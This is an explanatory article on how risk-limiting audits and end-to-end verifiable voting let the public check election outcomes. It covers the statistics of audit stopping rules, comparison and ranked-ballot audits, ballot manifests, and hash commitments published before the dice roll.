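# Risk-limiting audits and end-to-end verifiable voting: how citizens can check an election, and whether they could check an AI's conclusions the same way

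## What does it take for voters to be able to check an election result?

Verifying an election means checking the announced result against evidence of how people voted. In most elections, officials do this and everyone else trusts them. Two kinds of methods let outsiders do part of the checking. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye, in front of observers, until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. In end-to-end verifiable voting, each voter takes home a receipt and the election authority publishes a coded record of every vote. Voters can use their receipts to confirm that their own vote is in the published record, and anyone can confirm the total.

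Here, "result" means the winning candidates, not the exact tally, which is how Appel and Stark (2020) define an election's outcome in *Evidence-Based Elections*. They argue that every way of counting votes, including by hand, produces some errors, so a check that required a perfect total would fail many honest elections.

### The path of a vote

Many voters in the United States fill in an oval beside a candidate's name and feed the paper ballot into an optical scanner. Problems can start before they vote. For each election, someone loads the machines with a file of contests and candidates, typically from a memory card or USB stick. Appel and Stark point out that the same device can carry vote-stealing software, even to a machine that is never connected to the internet. A badly laid-out ballot can also lead voters to overlook contests or mark too many names.

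The voter then marks her ballot. If she uses a pen, she makes the mark on the paper herself. Some places use touchscreens instead. A direct-recording machine adds each vote to a counter in its memory, and if it prints no paper, the only record is what its software wrote. A ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot from the voter's touches, but faulty or altered software can print a name she did not choose.

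Then the scanner has to read the paper accurately. Scanners do this well when nobody interferes. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, with 2.4 million votes, the machine totals agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%. But a scanner running an attacker's software could output any numbers.

After that, the paper ballot and the electronic count go to different places. The ballot goes into a box and the box goes into storage, where ballots can go missing or extra ones can appear. The count goes to a central office, where another program adds up the totals from all the polling places. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, list lost ballots, failed memory cards and counts with more votes than voters among the visible failures. They add that an election can look orderly and still have the wrong outcome.

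Researchers group these hazards into three links. A vote is cast as intended if the ballot or electronic record matches the voter's choice, recorded as cast if that record reaches the collection of votes unaltered, and tallied as recorded if the announced total correctly adds up the collection. *The Future of Voting* (Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues, 2015), a study of internet voting, adds two earlier stages, setting up the election and distributing the ballots, and a later one, announcing the result. Checking the three links also doesn't reveal votes that no voter cast. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) notes that, to detect those, someone must also be able to check the list of people who voted.

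### Why secrecy gets in the way

A bank customer who suspects a mistake can compare her statement with her receipts and show both to the bank or a court. Proving what she paid harms nobody, but a voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, and an employer or relative can demand the proof and punish her for it. Bernhard and colleagues therefore require that voters be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. Ordinary encryption does not meet this requirement. The recipient of an encrypted payment can decrypt it, but even the candidate who receives a vote should not be able to read it. A voter under pressure may also decrypt her own vote for the person pressuring her.

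Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, trace the modern secret ballot to the Australian colonies in 1856. Until then, each party could print its own ballot paper, and the paper's size and style showed how a person had voted. The colonies made all ballots identical and had people mark them alone in a booth before dropping them in a box. Once a ballot is in the box, not even the person who marked it can tell it from the others.

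Benaloh and colleagues show the conflict by building up a voting system in steps. First, the authority posts every voter's name and vote on a public list. Each voter can check her own line and anyone can count the votes, so nobody has to trust an official, but no vote is private. The authority then replaces the names with pseudonyms, but a bully can still demand a voter's pseudonym and look up her vote. A dishonest authority can also give one pseudonym to several people who are likely to vote the same way. If they do, each finds her vote on the same line, and the authority can fill the spare lines as it likes.

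Publishing ballots can reveal how people voted, even if the ballots are anonymous. If a ballot has many contests, or asks voters to rank many candidates, there are more ways to complete it than there are voters. A vote buyer can assign each person a particular pattern and look for it when officials publish the ballots. Bernhard and colleagues call this the Italian attack, after a practice once prevalent in Sicily. Anyone who wants to publish evidence about an election has to account for this risk.

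### Watching the count

The traditional way to check an election, much older than computers, is to have people watch it. Observers see that each eligible voter receives one ballot paper and deposits one, and that no paper enters the box from anywhere else. When voting closes, they watch officials open the box and count the ballots aloud or in piles. Observers need no training beyond the ability to read and count, and when they come from rival parties, a mistake that favours one side is seen by someone with a reason to object. The ballots also remain available for a second count. Hand counters make errors, and Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, describes the usual remedy. If a hand count disagrees with the machine, it is repeated until the counters are confident that the machine was wrong. Stark still treats the hand count as the "gold standard".

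Keeler and Smyth note that this method gives assurance only as far as observers can monitor, and an observer can follow one table in one room. Postal votes pass through places where nobody is watching before they reach the count. Long ballots also take more work to count. One Tennessee ballot in 2018 had 18 contests, so 10,000 ballots like it would need 180,000 separate readings. Typical voters, Benaloh and colleagues write, "have no eyes on the process", and they can do little if they distrust the officials.

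### Software independence and evidence-based elections

Computers removed most of the labour of counting, and almost all US jurisdictions now use them. But observers can't watch a program add votes as they could watch people count them. Testing the machines beforehand is a limited safeguard. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, cite a voting system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. The election lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of it. Rivest and Wack judge that trial runs on election day would probably have missed the fault.

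Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, concluded that an election result should not depend on the software being correct. They call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed software fault, whether a mistake or tampering, cannot change the outcome undetectably. An optical scanner meets this definition because people can count the same paper ballots by hand, but a paperless touchscreen does not, because its memory is the only record. They call a system "strongly software-independent" if officials can also correct the outcome without a new election. They acknowledge that a system may be software-independent for most voters but not for a blind voter, who may need software to read the printed ballot back to her.

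Experts disagree about whether ballot-marking devices are strongly software-independent. Rivest and Wack counted them as such because voters can inspect the printout before it goes into the scanner. Appel and Stark reply that voters mostly don't. They cite a study of the 2018 Tennessee election in which 47% of voters never looked at the printout and the rest looked for 3.9 seconds on average. In a separate experiment with real voters in a mock election, the machine changed one vote on every ballot, and 7% of the voters noticed. If a hacked device alters 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of the affected voters notice, about one voter in 285 will complain, and 4.65% of the votes will remain altered. The few who complain cannot prove that they selected a different name, and no responsible official would cancel an election on their word.

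Appel and Stark have the stronger argument, at least for elections in which voters behave as they did in those studies. Rivest and Wack themselves warned that a software-independent system becomes dependent on its software when the checks are hard to use. Appel and Stark conclude that it matters who detects an error and what that person can show to others, so they ask for two further properties. A system is contestable if a software fault that changes the outcome always produces public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials who have the right outcome can prove it to the public despite any faults.

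Both properties rest on the principle of evidence-based elections, which says that officials should name the winner and give the public convincing evidence that this candidate really won. For Appel and Stark, this generally means that eligible voters had the chance to vote, that voters verified their paper ballots, that there is good evidence of an unbroken chain of custody (no ballots were added, removed or changed), and that somebody checked the reported outcome against the paper. A paper record alone is not enough. About three quarters of Americans voted in 2016 on systems that produced one, yet Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate rules for preserving the paper or for examining it. In many states, the law made it hard even for a well-funded candidate to get access to the paper.

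### Two ways to produce the evidence

Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, developed risk-limiting audits in 2007 and published the first account the next year. Since 1965, California had required a hand count in 1% of each county's precincts, or small voting districts. That will expose a gross malfunction, but it cannot show in general that the right candidate won, because closer races require larger samples. Stark argued that no fixed percentage below 100 gives high confidence every time. Earlier proposals also had no rule for what to do when the sample contained a few small mistakes, as samples routinely do. Under Stark's procedure, officials presume that the reported outcome is wrong and keep sampling until the ballots provide strong enough evidence that it is right, or until they have counted everything. If the outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct it is at most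 the risk limit, a figure chosen in advance. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of being corrected. Verified Voting's *What is a Risk-Limiting Audit?* (2022), a handout from an American election-security group, lists the practical conditions: paper ballots, a reliable list of where they are stored (the ballot manifest), a sound chain of custody, and a process the public can observe.

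End-to-end verifiable voting is older. *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems* (Jonker, Mauw and Pang, 2013) traces it to 1981, when the cryptographer David Chaum published a technique for anonymous messages and remarked in one paragraph that it might be used for voting. Many later designs gave voters a receipt for tracing their vote. In 1994 Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out that a voter could show such a receipt to a vote buyer. Designers fixed this with cryptography so complicated that it held back use in real elections. Chaum and another cryptographer, Andrew Neff, then each looked for a check that ordinary voters could manage, and their 2004 proposals led to the three links. Chaum's *Secret Ballot Receipts* describes a two-layer printout that the voter can read in the booth. Once she separates the layers and hands one in, the one she keeps is unreadable but can still be checked.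 She later looks for it on a public list of recorded votes, called the bulletin board.

An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it samples. An end-to-end system doesn't depend on trusted storage of paper, but enough voters must check their receipts. Bernhard and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that the audit still protects the outcome if too few voters check. Dzieduszycka-Suinat and colleagues advise against any internet voting in public elections until end-to-end systems have been widely used at polling places. Appel and Stark say that no known technology can secure internet voting, since an attacker who controls a voter's phone can change the vote before the phone encrypts it.

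### Watching, performing, and choosing whom to rely on

Citizens can take part in such checks in several ways. One is to watch, in person or by video, while somebody else carries out the check, which requires being able to tell whether they do it properly. Party observers have long done this, and it is most of what a risk-limiting audit offers the public, since officials handle the ballots and run the calculation. Bernhard and colleagues see shifting complexity from voters to auditors as an advantage of audits.

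Performing a check means doing it oneself, as when a voter looks up her receipt on the bulletin board or a programmer recomputes the published total. Only the voter can make some of these checks. Nobody else knows which name she meant to choose, so only she can tell whether the machine recorded it correctly, and she has to check while she is voting.

Everybody else has to rely on someone else's check, but they can choose whose. Chaum imagined a group such as the League of Women Voters waiting outside the polling place with a hand-held scanner to test people's receipts, with a second group's scanner available to settle a false alarm. In the scheme of Benaloh and colleagues, parties, newspapers and campaign groups could each write their own software to check the count, and a voter could use whichever she trusted, or several. One honest checker is enough to overturn a false total if it can point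 to a specific error that others can confirm. An audit offers less choice, because its evidence may convince only the people who watched it and those who trust them. A voter whose party sent no observer has to rely on another group's observer or take the officials' word.

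## How does a risk-limiting audit know when to stop?

The auditors update a score after each ballot they examine. The score starts at 1 and measures how badly the ballots seen so far fit the assumption that the reported winner did not win (the null hypothesis). When the score reaches a level set before the audit, the auditors reject that assumption, confirm the winner and stop. At any point before then, they may switch to a full hand count if they think it would be less work.

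A sample can confirm the reported winner, but only a full hand count can replace one. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) points out that the audit therefore cannot harm a correct result. If the reported winner really won, an unlucky sample can at worst make officials count all the ballots needlessly.

### What the risk limit promises

The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit leaves a wrong outcome uncorrected. Many states that use these audits set no figure for it in law, and *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) describes 5% as a common choice. Lindeman and Stark warn that a 5% limit does not mean there is a 95% chance that the confirmed winner really won, because the limit applies only to elections whose reported outcome is wrong.

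Suppose officials audit 1,000 contests at a 5% risk limit, and 20 of the reported outcomes are wrong. On average, the audits miss at most one of those 20. The other 980 remain correct, so about 999 of the 1,000 final results are correct. If all 1,000 reported outcomes are wrong, the audits miss up to 50 on average, and every winner confirmed by a sample actually lost. The risk limit is 5% in both cases, but the chance that a confirmed winner really won depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong, which the risk limit does not measure.

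The limit holds whatever caused the error, whether a programming mistake, a broken scanner or fraud, provided that the paper ballots are trustworthy. It is a worst-case figure, and the chance of missing the error is far smaller for most of the ways an outcome could be wrong.

### Reading ballots without the machine's records

In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors use nothing from the voting system except the reported result. The simplest and most widely tried method is the one that Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, designed. With two candidates it works like this:

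1. Let s be the winner's reported share of the votes. Set the score, T, to 1.
2. Draw one ballot at random from all the ballots, read it and put it back.
3. If it shows a vote for the winner, multiply T by 2s. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply T by 2(1 − s). If it shows neither, leave T alone.
4. Stop if T has reached 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. Otherwise, draw again.

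If the machines reported a 60–40 result, each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.2 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. T starts at 1, so two ballots for the winner, one for the loser and another for the winner take it to 1.2, 1.44, 1.15 and 1.38. If the first 17 ballots were all for the winner, T would reach 22.2 and the audit would end. A more typical sample of 150 ballots, with 90 for the winner and 60 for the loser, brings T to 20.5, just enough to stop. But if the first 100 ballots split evenly, T falls to 0.13, and the auditors will have to examine many more.

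The two multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. The chance of drawing a ballot for the winner is 0.6 in a 60–40 election and 0.5 in a tied one, and 0.6 divided by 0.5 is 1.2. For the loser's ballots, 0.4 divided by 0.5 is 0.8. T is therefore how many times likelier the whole sample is under the reported result than under a tie.

The auditors check T after every ballot, and someone who keeps checking a statistic until it looks good will usually be misled eventually. *ALPHA* (Stark 2022) gives a short proof that this cannot happen here more often than the risk limit allows. The proof uses a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, which is easiest to understand in terms of gambling. Think of T as the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that each ballot will be for the reported winner. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply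 his money by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average he neither gains nor loses. Suppose he stops as soon as he has 20 dollars. Because the game is fair, he still cannot expect to leave with more than the one dollar he brought. If he reached 20 dollars more often than once in 20 attempts, his average would be above one dollar. So the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long he plays.

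If the reported winner lost outright, the game is worse than fair, so the gambler's chance is even lower. By the same reasoning, if a reported 60–40 result was really 40–60, the chance of confirming the wrong winner is below one in 8,000. The risk comes close to 5% only when the reported winner really tied or lost very narrowly.

### Why the margin matters and the electorate hardly does

The expected length of an audit follows from how fast T grows. It is easier to follow its logarithm, because multiplying T by a number means adding to its logarithm. If the reported share is right, each ballot adds on average

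s × ln(2s) + (1 − s) × ln(2(1 − s)),

and the auditors can stop when the total reaches ln 20, which is about 3.00. For 60–40, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or 0.0201 per ballot, and dividing 3.00 by 0.0201 gives 149 ballots. For 55–45, the gain is 0.00501 and the answer is 598 ballots. For 51–49, the gain is only 0.0002 and the answer is about 14,980. T usually overshoots 20 slightly on the last ballot, and allowing for this raises the three figures to about 153, 608 and 15,030.

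At a 5% risk limit, the number of ballots to check is roughly 6 divided by the square of the margin. A margin of 10 points (0.10) requires about 600 ballots, and a margin of 5 points requires about 2,400. The risk limit matters much less. Tightening it from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more ballots, while narrowing the margin from 10 points to 2 requires 25 times as many.

This calculation doesn't use the number of ballots cast. A ballot drawn at random has a 60% chance of showing a vote for a candidate with 60% of the vote, whether the box holds ten thousand ballots or ten million. In California's 2008 presidential election, voters cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama received 61.1% in the machine count. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win at a 10% risk limit by reading about 97 ballots. About 24 of them would have come from Los Angeles County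 and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. Lindeman and colleagues made the same calculation for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found that the expected sample was 307 ballots or fewer in half of them.

Sampling saves little work in small elections. A town where 1,000 people voted and the result was 55–45 would also need about 610 draws, so its officials might as well count every ballot. The sample sizes are also averages. At 60–40 the standard deviation is roughly 120 ballots, so many audits will end well before the 150th ballot and some will run past the 300th. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods*, a chart for election officials, lists this unpredictability among the drawbacks of ballot polling.

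### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

Auditors can examine far fewer ballots if the voting system exports a cast-vote record for every ballot and they can match each record to its paper ballot. In this method, called a ballot-level comparison audit, they first check that the records add up to the announced totals. Then they draw ballots at random and compare their reading of each one with the machine's record.

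In an election with 10,000 ballots, a 10-point margin is 1,000 votes. Each wrong record can inflate the reported winner's lead by at most two votes, by counting a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. So if the reported winner did not win, at least 500 of the records, or 5%, must be wrong. When 5% of the records are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots all match their records is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Fifty-nine matches in a row would therefore be enough for a 5% risk limit. With a 2-point margin, as few as 1% of the records could be wrong, so the audit would need 299 matches in a row.

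This bare version would fail at the first mistake, and some mistakes are certain because voters make faint or stray marks. The method that Lindeman and Stark describe tolerates errors but requires a few more ballots. Its score also starts at 1, and each matching ballot multiplies it by 1/(1 − m/2.078), where m is the margin. With a 10-point margin, the multiplier is 1.0506, and it takes 61 matching ballots to bring the score just past 20, compared with 310 for a 2-point margin.

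| Reported result | Margin | Ballot polling, expected sample | Ballot-level comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 | 30 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 610 | 61 |
| 51–49 | 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |

*Ballots to read at a 5% risk limit, if every ballot shows a valid vote for one of the two candidates.*

Comparison has such an advantage in close races because its sample size grows in proportion to 1 divided by the margin, rather than 1 divided by the margin squared. A pollster trying to tell 51% from 50% has to average out the luck of which ballots were drawn. In a comparison audit, nearly every ballot matches its record whichever candidate it is for, so it makes little difference which ballots are drawn.

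A discrepancy counts against the winner if the machine's record was kinder to the winner than the paper is. Such errors are called overstatements. If the machine saw a blank where the paper shows a vote for the loser, the overstatement is one vote, and it roughly halves the score. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner where the paper shows one for the loser, the overstatement is two votes, and the score falls to about a twenty-fifth of what it was. (The constant in the formula is 2.078 because, with exactly 2, a single two-vote overstatement would reduce the score to zero and force a full count.)

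Lindeman and Stark convert these losses into extra ballots to check. With a margin of 10 points, a one-vote overstatement adds 14 ballots and a two-vote overstatement adds 70, so the 61-ballot audit grows to about 75 ballots after one faint mark and to about 131 after one switched vote. With a margin of 2 points, the increases are 70 and 350. These increases do not depend on the risk limit. An error that understates the winner's margin lets the auditors stop a little sooner, but it saves fewer ballots than an overstatement of the same size adds. It makes sense for a switched vote to add so many ballots, because a working scanner may miss a light mark but should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

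Some voting systems can export only subtotals for batches of ballots, such as all the ballots one scanner read. Auditors can then use batch comparison, in which they draw whole batches at random, count each by hand and compare the result with the machine's subtotal. A few batches could hold all the errors, so auditors must draw enough batches to have a good chance of including one of them, and count every ballot in each. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 random ballots as from 100 random precincts. For Connecticut, with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reports that batch comparison would require people to read more than 500,000 ballots, against about 1,200 for ballot-level comparison. The 1,200 is about twice what the formula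 above gives for a sample without discrepancies, so it presumably allows for some.

### Auditing a whole ballot paper

Most American ballots contain many contests, and auditors would like to check all of them with one sample. Local contests make this hard because each appears on only a small share of the county's ballots. Suppose the winner of a school-board seat led by 10 points among the 1% of ballots that include the contest. That lead is only a tenth of a point across all the county's ballots, so even a comparison audit would need to examine about 6,200 ballots to confirm it. For a smaller district, auditors would have to count every ballot.

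Glazer and colleagues use the cast-vote records to identify which ballots contain each contest, then sample only those ballots for that contest. Because the records may be wrong about this, their method scores any sampled ballot that turns out not to contain the contest in the way least favourable to the winner. Using data from Orange County, California, they estimated that checking all 181 contests of 2020 at a 5% risk limit would have required hand-counting all 3.09 million ballot sheets under the older method, but only about 20,100 under theirs, including a full count of one tied contest. For the 214 contests of 2022, the estimate was 62,250 sheets out of nearly two million. No jurisdiction required audits of every contest when they wrote, and they object to officials who audit a single race and then declare that the whole system works.

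### One question for many voting rules

The methods so far compare a winner with a loser, but some elections require a two-thirds majority, and others award points or ask voters to rank the candidates. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, showed that auditors can audit elections under most of these rules the same way. His framework, SHANGRLA, turns an election result into a list of claims, each of the form "the average of these numbers is greater than one half".

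The numbers come from a scoring rule called an assorter. To check that Alice beat Bob, the auditors score a ballot 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob and ½ if it is for neither or both. Alice won if and only if the average over all ballots is above ½. If 4,000 of 10,000 ballots are for Alice, 3,500 are for Bob and 2,500 are for neither, the total score is 4,000 + 1,250 = 5,250 and the average is 0.525. Doubling the 0.025 above ½ gives Alice's margin of 5 percentage points.

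Other voting rules need different assorters or more claims:

- With several candidates or seats, every winner must have beaten every loser. Eight candidates for three seats make 3 × 5 = 15 claims.
- If Alice needs two thirds of the valid votes, each ballot for her scores 0.75 and each ballot for anyone else scores 0. With exactly two thirds, the average is then exactly one half.
- If voters give candidates points, the score depends on the difference between Alice's points and Bob's on the same ballot.

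Instant-runoff contests are harder to audit. Voters rank the candidates, officials eliminate whoever has the fewest votes, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to its next choice, until one candidate wins. Checking every elimination would be laborious, and many of them do not affect who wins. Stark instead uses claims that Michelle Blom, Peter Stuckey and Vanessa Teague devised. One type of claim is that more ballots rank Ann first than mention Ben anywhere. If that is true, Ben cannot overtake Ann, whatever order the others are eliminated in. A second type is that Ann is ahead of Ben once certain other candidates are gone. The auditors choose a set of claims that together rule out every winner except the reported one. In an instant-runoff contest, though, a claim in the set can be false even when the reported winner is correct, and the auditors would then have to count every ballot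 unnecessarily.

Auditors can test 15 claims at a 5% limit each and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong outcome. Researchers who run many tests ordinarily have to make each one stricter, because every test adds another chance of error. Auditors don't, because they stop only after establishing every claim. If the outcome is wrong, at least one claim is false, and the chance of wrongly accepting that claim is at most 5%. The chance of accepting all 15 cannot be greater.

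Comparison audits fit the same form. The auditors apply the assorter to both the machine's record and the paper, and test whether the average difference is too small to change the result. SHANGRLA also has a rule for missing ballots, which Stark calls "phantoms to evil zombies". If the auditors draw a missing ballot, they score it as badly for the winner as they can, so a careless or dishonest official gains nothing by losing ballots.

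### Adjusting to the ballots already seen

BRAVO can lead to an unnecessary full hand count when the machines name the right winner but overstate the winner's share. Suppose they reported 60–40 and the truth was 52–48. The auditors would multiply T by 1.2 or 0.8 for each ballot, which tends to shrink T whenever the winner's true share is below about 55%. The audit would most likely end in a full hand count, though a BRAVO audit using the true shares would need only about 3,800 ballots on average. Lindeman and Stark reduce this problem by having auditors base the multipliers on a slightly lower share than the reported one, such as 59% instead of 60%. They also have auditors order a full count once T falls below about one hundredth, so that they don't keep sampling when it is unlikely to confirm the result.

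Stark's ALPHA deals with this problem more thoroughly. Before each draw, the auditors estimate the winner's share from the ballots they have already read, and use that estimate instead of the reported share to set the next two multipliers. The gambler can therefore change his bet as he learns. The guarantee still holds because he fixes each bet before he sees the next ballot, so under a tie every round is still fair. In some of Stark's examples where the reported shares are wrong but the reported winner is right, ALPHA needs samples 100,000 times smaller than BRAVO's. When the reported shares are exactly right, ALPHA needs slightly larger samples than BRAVO, which on average needs the fewest ballots of any method that returns each ballot to the pile.

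ALPHA also lets auditors set aside the ballots they have read, which BRAVO in its original form does not. Suppose the first 100 of 1,000 ballots include 60 for the winner. For the election to be a tie, only 440 of the remaining 900, or 48.9%, could be for the winner, so each further ballot for the winner is slightly stronger evidence than the last. Because ALPHA accepts any range of scores, it works with every assorter in SHANGRLA, for both ballot polling and comparison. Researchers now use it as a component of larger audits. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) keeps an ALPHA-style score for each seat, under the assumption that the reported party did not win it, and combines the scores to test claims about many seats at once.

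### Ranked ballots and several seats

Auditors have struggled longest with the single transferable vote, or STV. Scottish councils, Ireland, Malta and the Australian Senate use it to fill several seats from ranked ballots. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat. The votes above the quota are surplus, so each of the winner's ballots passes to its next choice at a reduced weight. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out. The reduced weight depends on how many votes the winner had on winning, so a chance difference in when an early winner reaches the quota can affect the rest of the count.

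*Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) gives an extreme case from the Scottish council area of Perth and Kinross in 2012. With 3,689 ballots and three seats, the quota was 923. Henry Anderson reached it in the third round with 923.37 votes. Because he had already won, later transfers skipped him, and Alan Jack took the last seat ahead of Anderson's party colleague Wilma Lumsden. If one voter who ranked Anderson first and Lumsden second had stayed at home, Anderson would have missed the quota in that round, more votes would have passed through him to Lumsden, and she would have won Jack's seat. No sample can rule out an error of one ballot, so only a full recount could confirm the result.

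Most STV elections are more robust, and the closest calls in the count often don't affect who wins. In one district of Portland, Oregon, in 2024, two candidates tied for last place with 1,141 votes each. Only a full recount could confirm which of them should have been eliminated first, but both were certain to be eliminated, and the winners would have been the same. It is hard for auditors to show that such details are harmless without checking them all.

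Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, do this with SHANGRLA-style claims. They first test upper and lower bounds on the reduced weight of an early winner's ballots, then check whether the other winners would still win at any weight between those bounds. The method works only if at least one candidate reached the quota on first choices. Among Scottish contests that met this condition, they could design an audit of all the winners in 58% of the 252 with three seats and 32% of the 261 with four. In most of the rest, they could confirm some of the winners, which they call a partial audit.

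*STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann, 2026) takes a more general approach. It maps every route the count could have taken if the totals in each round were off by up to a chosen number of votes. If all the routes lead to the same winners, the auditors only need to test that the correct count follows one of them, without finding out which. Heitzmann simulated such audits for 26 elections at a 5% risk limit, after deliberately corrupting 2% of the machine records.

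With one statistical test, his audits succeeded in every election except a council race in New South Wales, where 21 votes out of nearly 20,000 decided the last round. The elections included all six Australian states' 2025 Senate contests, and Heitzmann calls this the first published risk-limiting audit of a six-seat Senate contest. For Victoria, a sample of about 20,500 of the 4.1 million ballots was enough, while Western Australia needed 108,000, or 7% of its ballots. But that test relies on a large-sample approximation, and auditors must fix the sample size in advance. With a test that has ALPHA's stricter kind of guarantee, only eight of the 26 audits succeeded, including just one six-seat audit, Tasmania's. Heitzmann expects the stricter test to do much better at real error rates, which are usually below 0.2%. A practical audit for large STV elections seems close, but nobody has yet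 shown one that combines small samples with the full guarantee.

Another option is to change the voting rule. Meek's method, a variant of STV, recalculates the quota and the weights in every round, so it no longer matters when a candidate was elected. Under Meek's method, the smallest margin auditors would need to check in the Perth and Kinross election is about 47 votes instead of 0.37. Meek's method would also have given the last seat to Lumsden.

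### Counting the ballots before sampling them

Reading 97 ballots may be enough to confirm a result in California, but auditors first need a way to draw them fairly. They use the ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each box holds. If three boxes hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, a random number between 1 and 822 picks out one ballot, and the number 254 means the 24th ballot in the second box. If the manifest says that a box holds fewer ballots than it does, the extra ones can never be drawn. Fuller and colleagues stress that errors in the manifest about as large as the margin are enough to void the risk limit. Officials cannot copy the numbers from the scanners, because the audit is supposed to work even if the scanners' software is faulty, so the standard practice is to count the paper in every box by hand.

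People who open postal ballots have to handle each one anyway, but where voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, making the manifest is extra work. That work grows with the size of the electorate, even though the sample does not. Fuller and colleagues estimate that it takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in a large state with a moderate margin.

Their remedy is to audit the manifest as well. Officials weigh the ballots in each box or measure the height of the stack, which gives a rough count that does not depend on software. They compare it with the scanner's more precise figure to rule out gross errors. Then they draw some boxes at random, giving larger boxes a higher chance of selection, and count the ballots in them by hand. If every hand count is close to the scanner's figure, the scanner's list as a whole is probably accurate enough to sample from. The auditors include the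 small remaining chance that the list is not accurate enough in the audit's total risk, which they keep within the limit. For California, with 16 million ballots and a 3% margin, Fuller and colleagues calculate that this would make a ballot-level comparison audit about 438 times faster and a ballot-polling audit 27 times faster. Those figures depend on a model of how long each task takes, and on officials being able to guarantee that the rough count for every box is accurate to within about 5%.

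A second difficulty is finding a particular ballot. To protect secrecy, scanners in polling places drop the ballots into a bin in no fixed order. Some print a number on each ballot that links it to its cast-vote record, but an auditor has to look through half the box on average to find a given number. Fuller and colleagues propose taking a ballot from the box at random, reading its number and looking up the record. This avoids the search but allows a new kind of fraud. A corrupted scanner could print the same number on several ballots, all pointing to one accurate record, and fill the unused records with invented votes that no auditor would ever look up. So the auditors must also check their sample for repeated numbers. To catch enough of them, the sample has to grow with the square root of the number of ballots cast, so the size of the electorate does matter in this audit. The method still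 compares well with ballot polling in close races. For Connecticut, with 1.7 million ballots and a 1% margin, it needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

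## What can an observer check in a risk-limiting audit, and what must be taken on trust?

Members of the public can usually watch two parts of a risk-limiting audit: the dice roll at a state office, which some states livestream, and the hand count in county offices over the following days. A computer uses the dice roll to choose which ballots to fetch, and after the count it calculates whether the sample gives strong enough evidence to stop the audit. Anyone can repeat these calculations at home if officials publish the right files. It is much harder to find out what happened to the ballots before the audit began.

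### Fixing the machine count before the draw

Officials have to commit to the ballot manifest and the machine count of every batch before anyone rolls the dice to choose the sample. Suppose a dishonest official has moved 20 votes to her candidate in each of 300 batches, and the auditors draw ten of those batches. If she can still edit the machine count, she can restore the true figures for those ten and move another 200 votes to her candidate in batches that nobody will open. The hand count will then match the machine count, and the wrong candidate will still win.

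Officials can prevent this by publishing either all the files or a hash commitment to them before the draw. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. Officials can therefore post the string first and release the file later, and anyone can confirm that the file has not changed.

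Georgia did this for its primary runoff of 16 June 2026. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), county workers hand-counted 401 batches, and the state released the manifests and machine tallies for every batch in the state. The hash of the tallies was tweeted at 3:58 p.m. on 25 June, the day the counting began. A reader can download the tallies, compute their hash with the standard function SHA-256 and compare it with the one in the tweet. This takes a few minutes and no knowledge of statistics. Officials would find it hard to backdate the tweet because the state does not run the platform.

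A matching hash proves only that the tallies have not changed since 3:58 p.m. To know that officials finalized them before the dice roll, a checker must also know when the roll took place. The state offered the hash as a check on the tallies, not the manifests. The manifest determines which batches the dice roll selects, so an official who could edit it after the roll could keep a doctored batch out of the sample. The state could easily post a second hash for the manifests.

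With both files, a home checker can also add up the batch tallies and compare the sums with the totals that officials announced. If they don't match, the auditors are testing a different result from the one the public heard.

### From dice to ballots

Rolling a ten-sided die repeatedly produces a long random number, called the seed, one digit at a time. Homan's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026) describes twenty people each rolling one die at the Georgia secretary of state's office in May 2026, with the doors open to the public. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) reports that ten department employees took turns rolling a 20-digit seed on a livestream that November.

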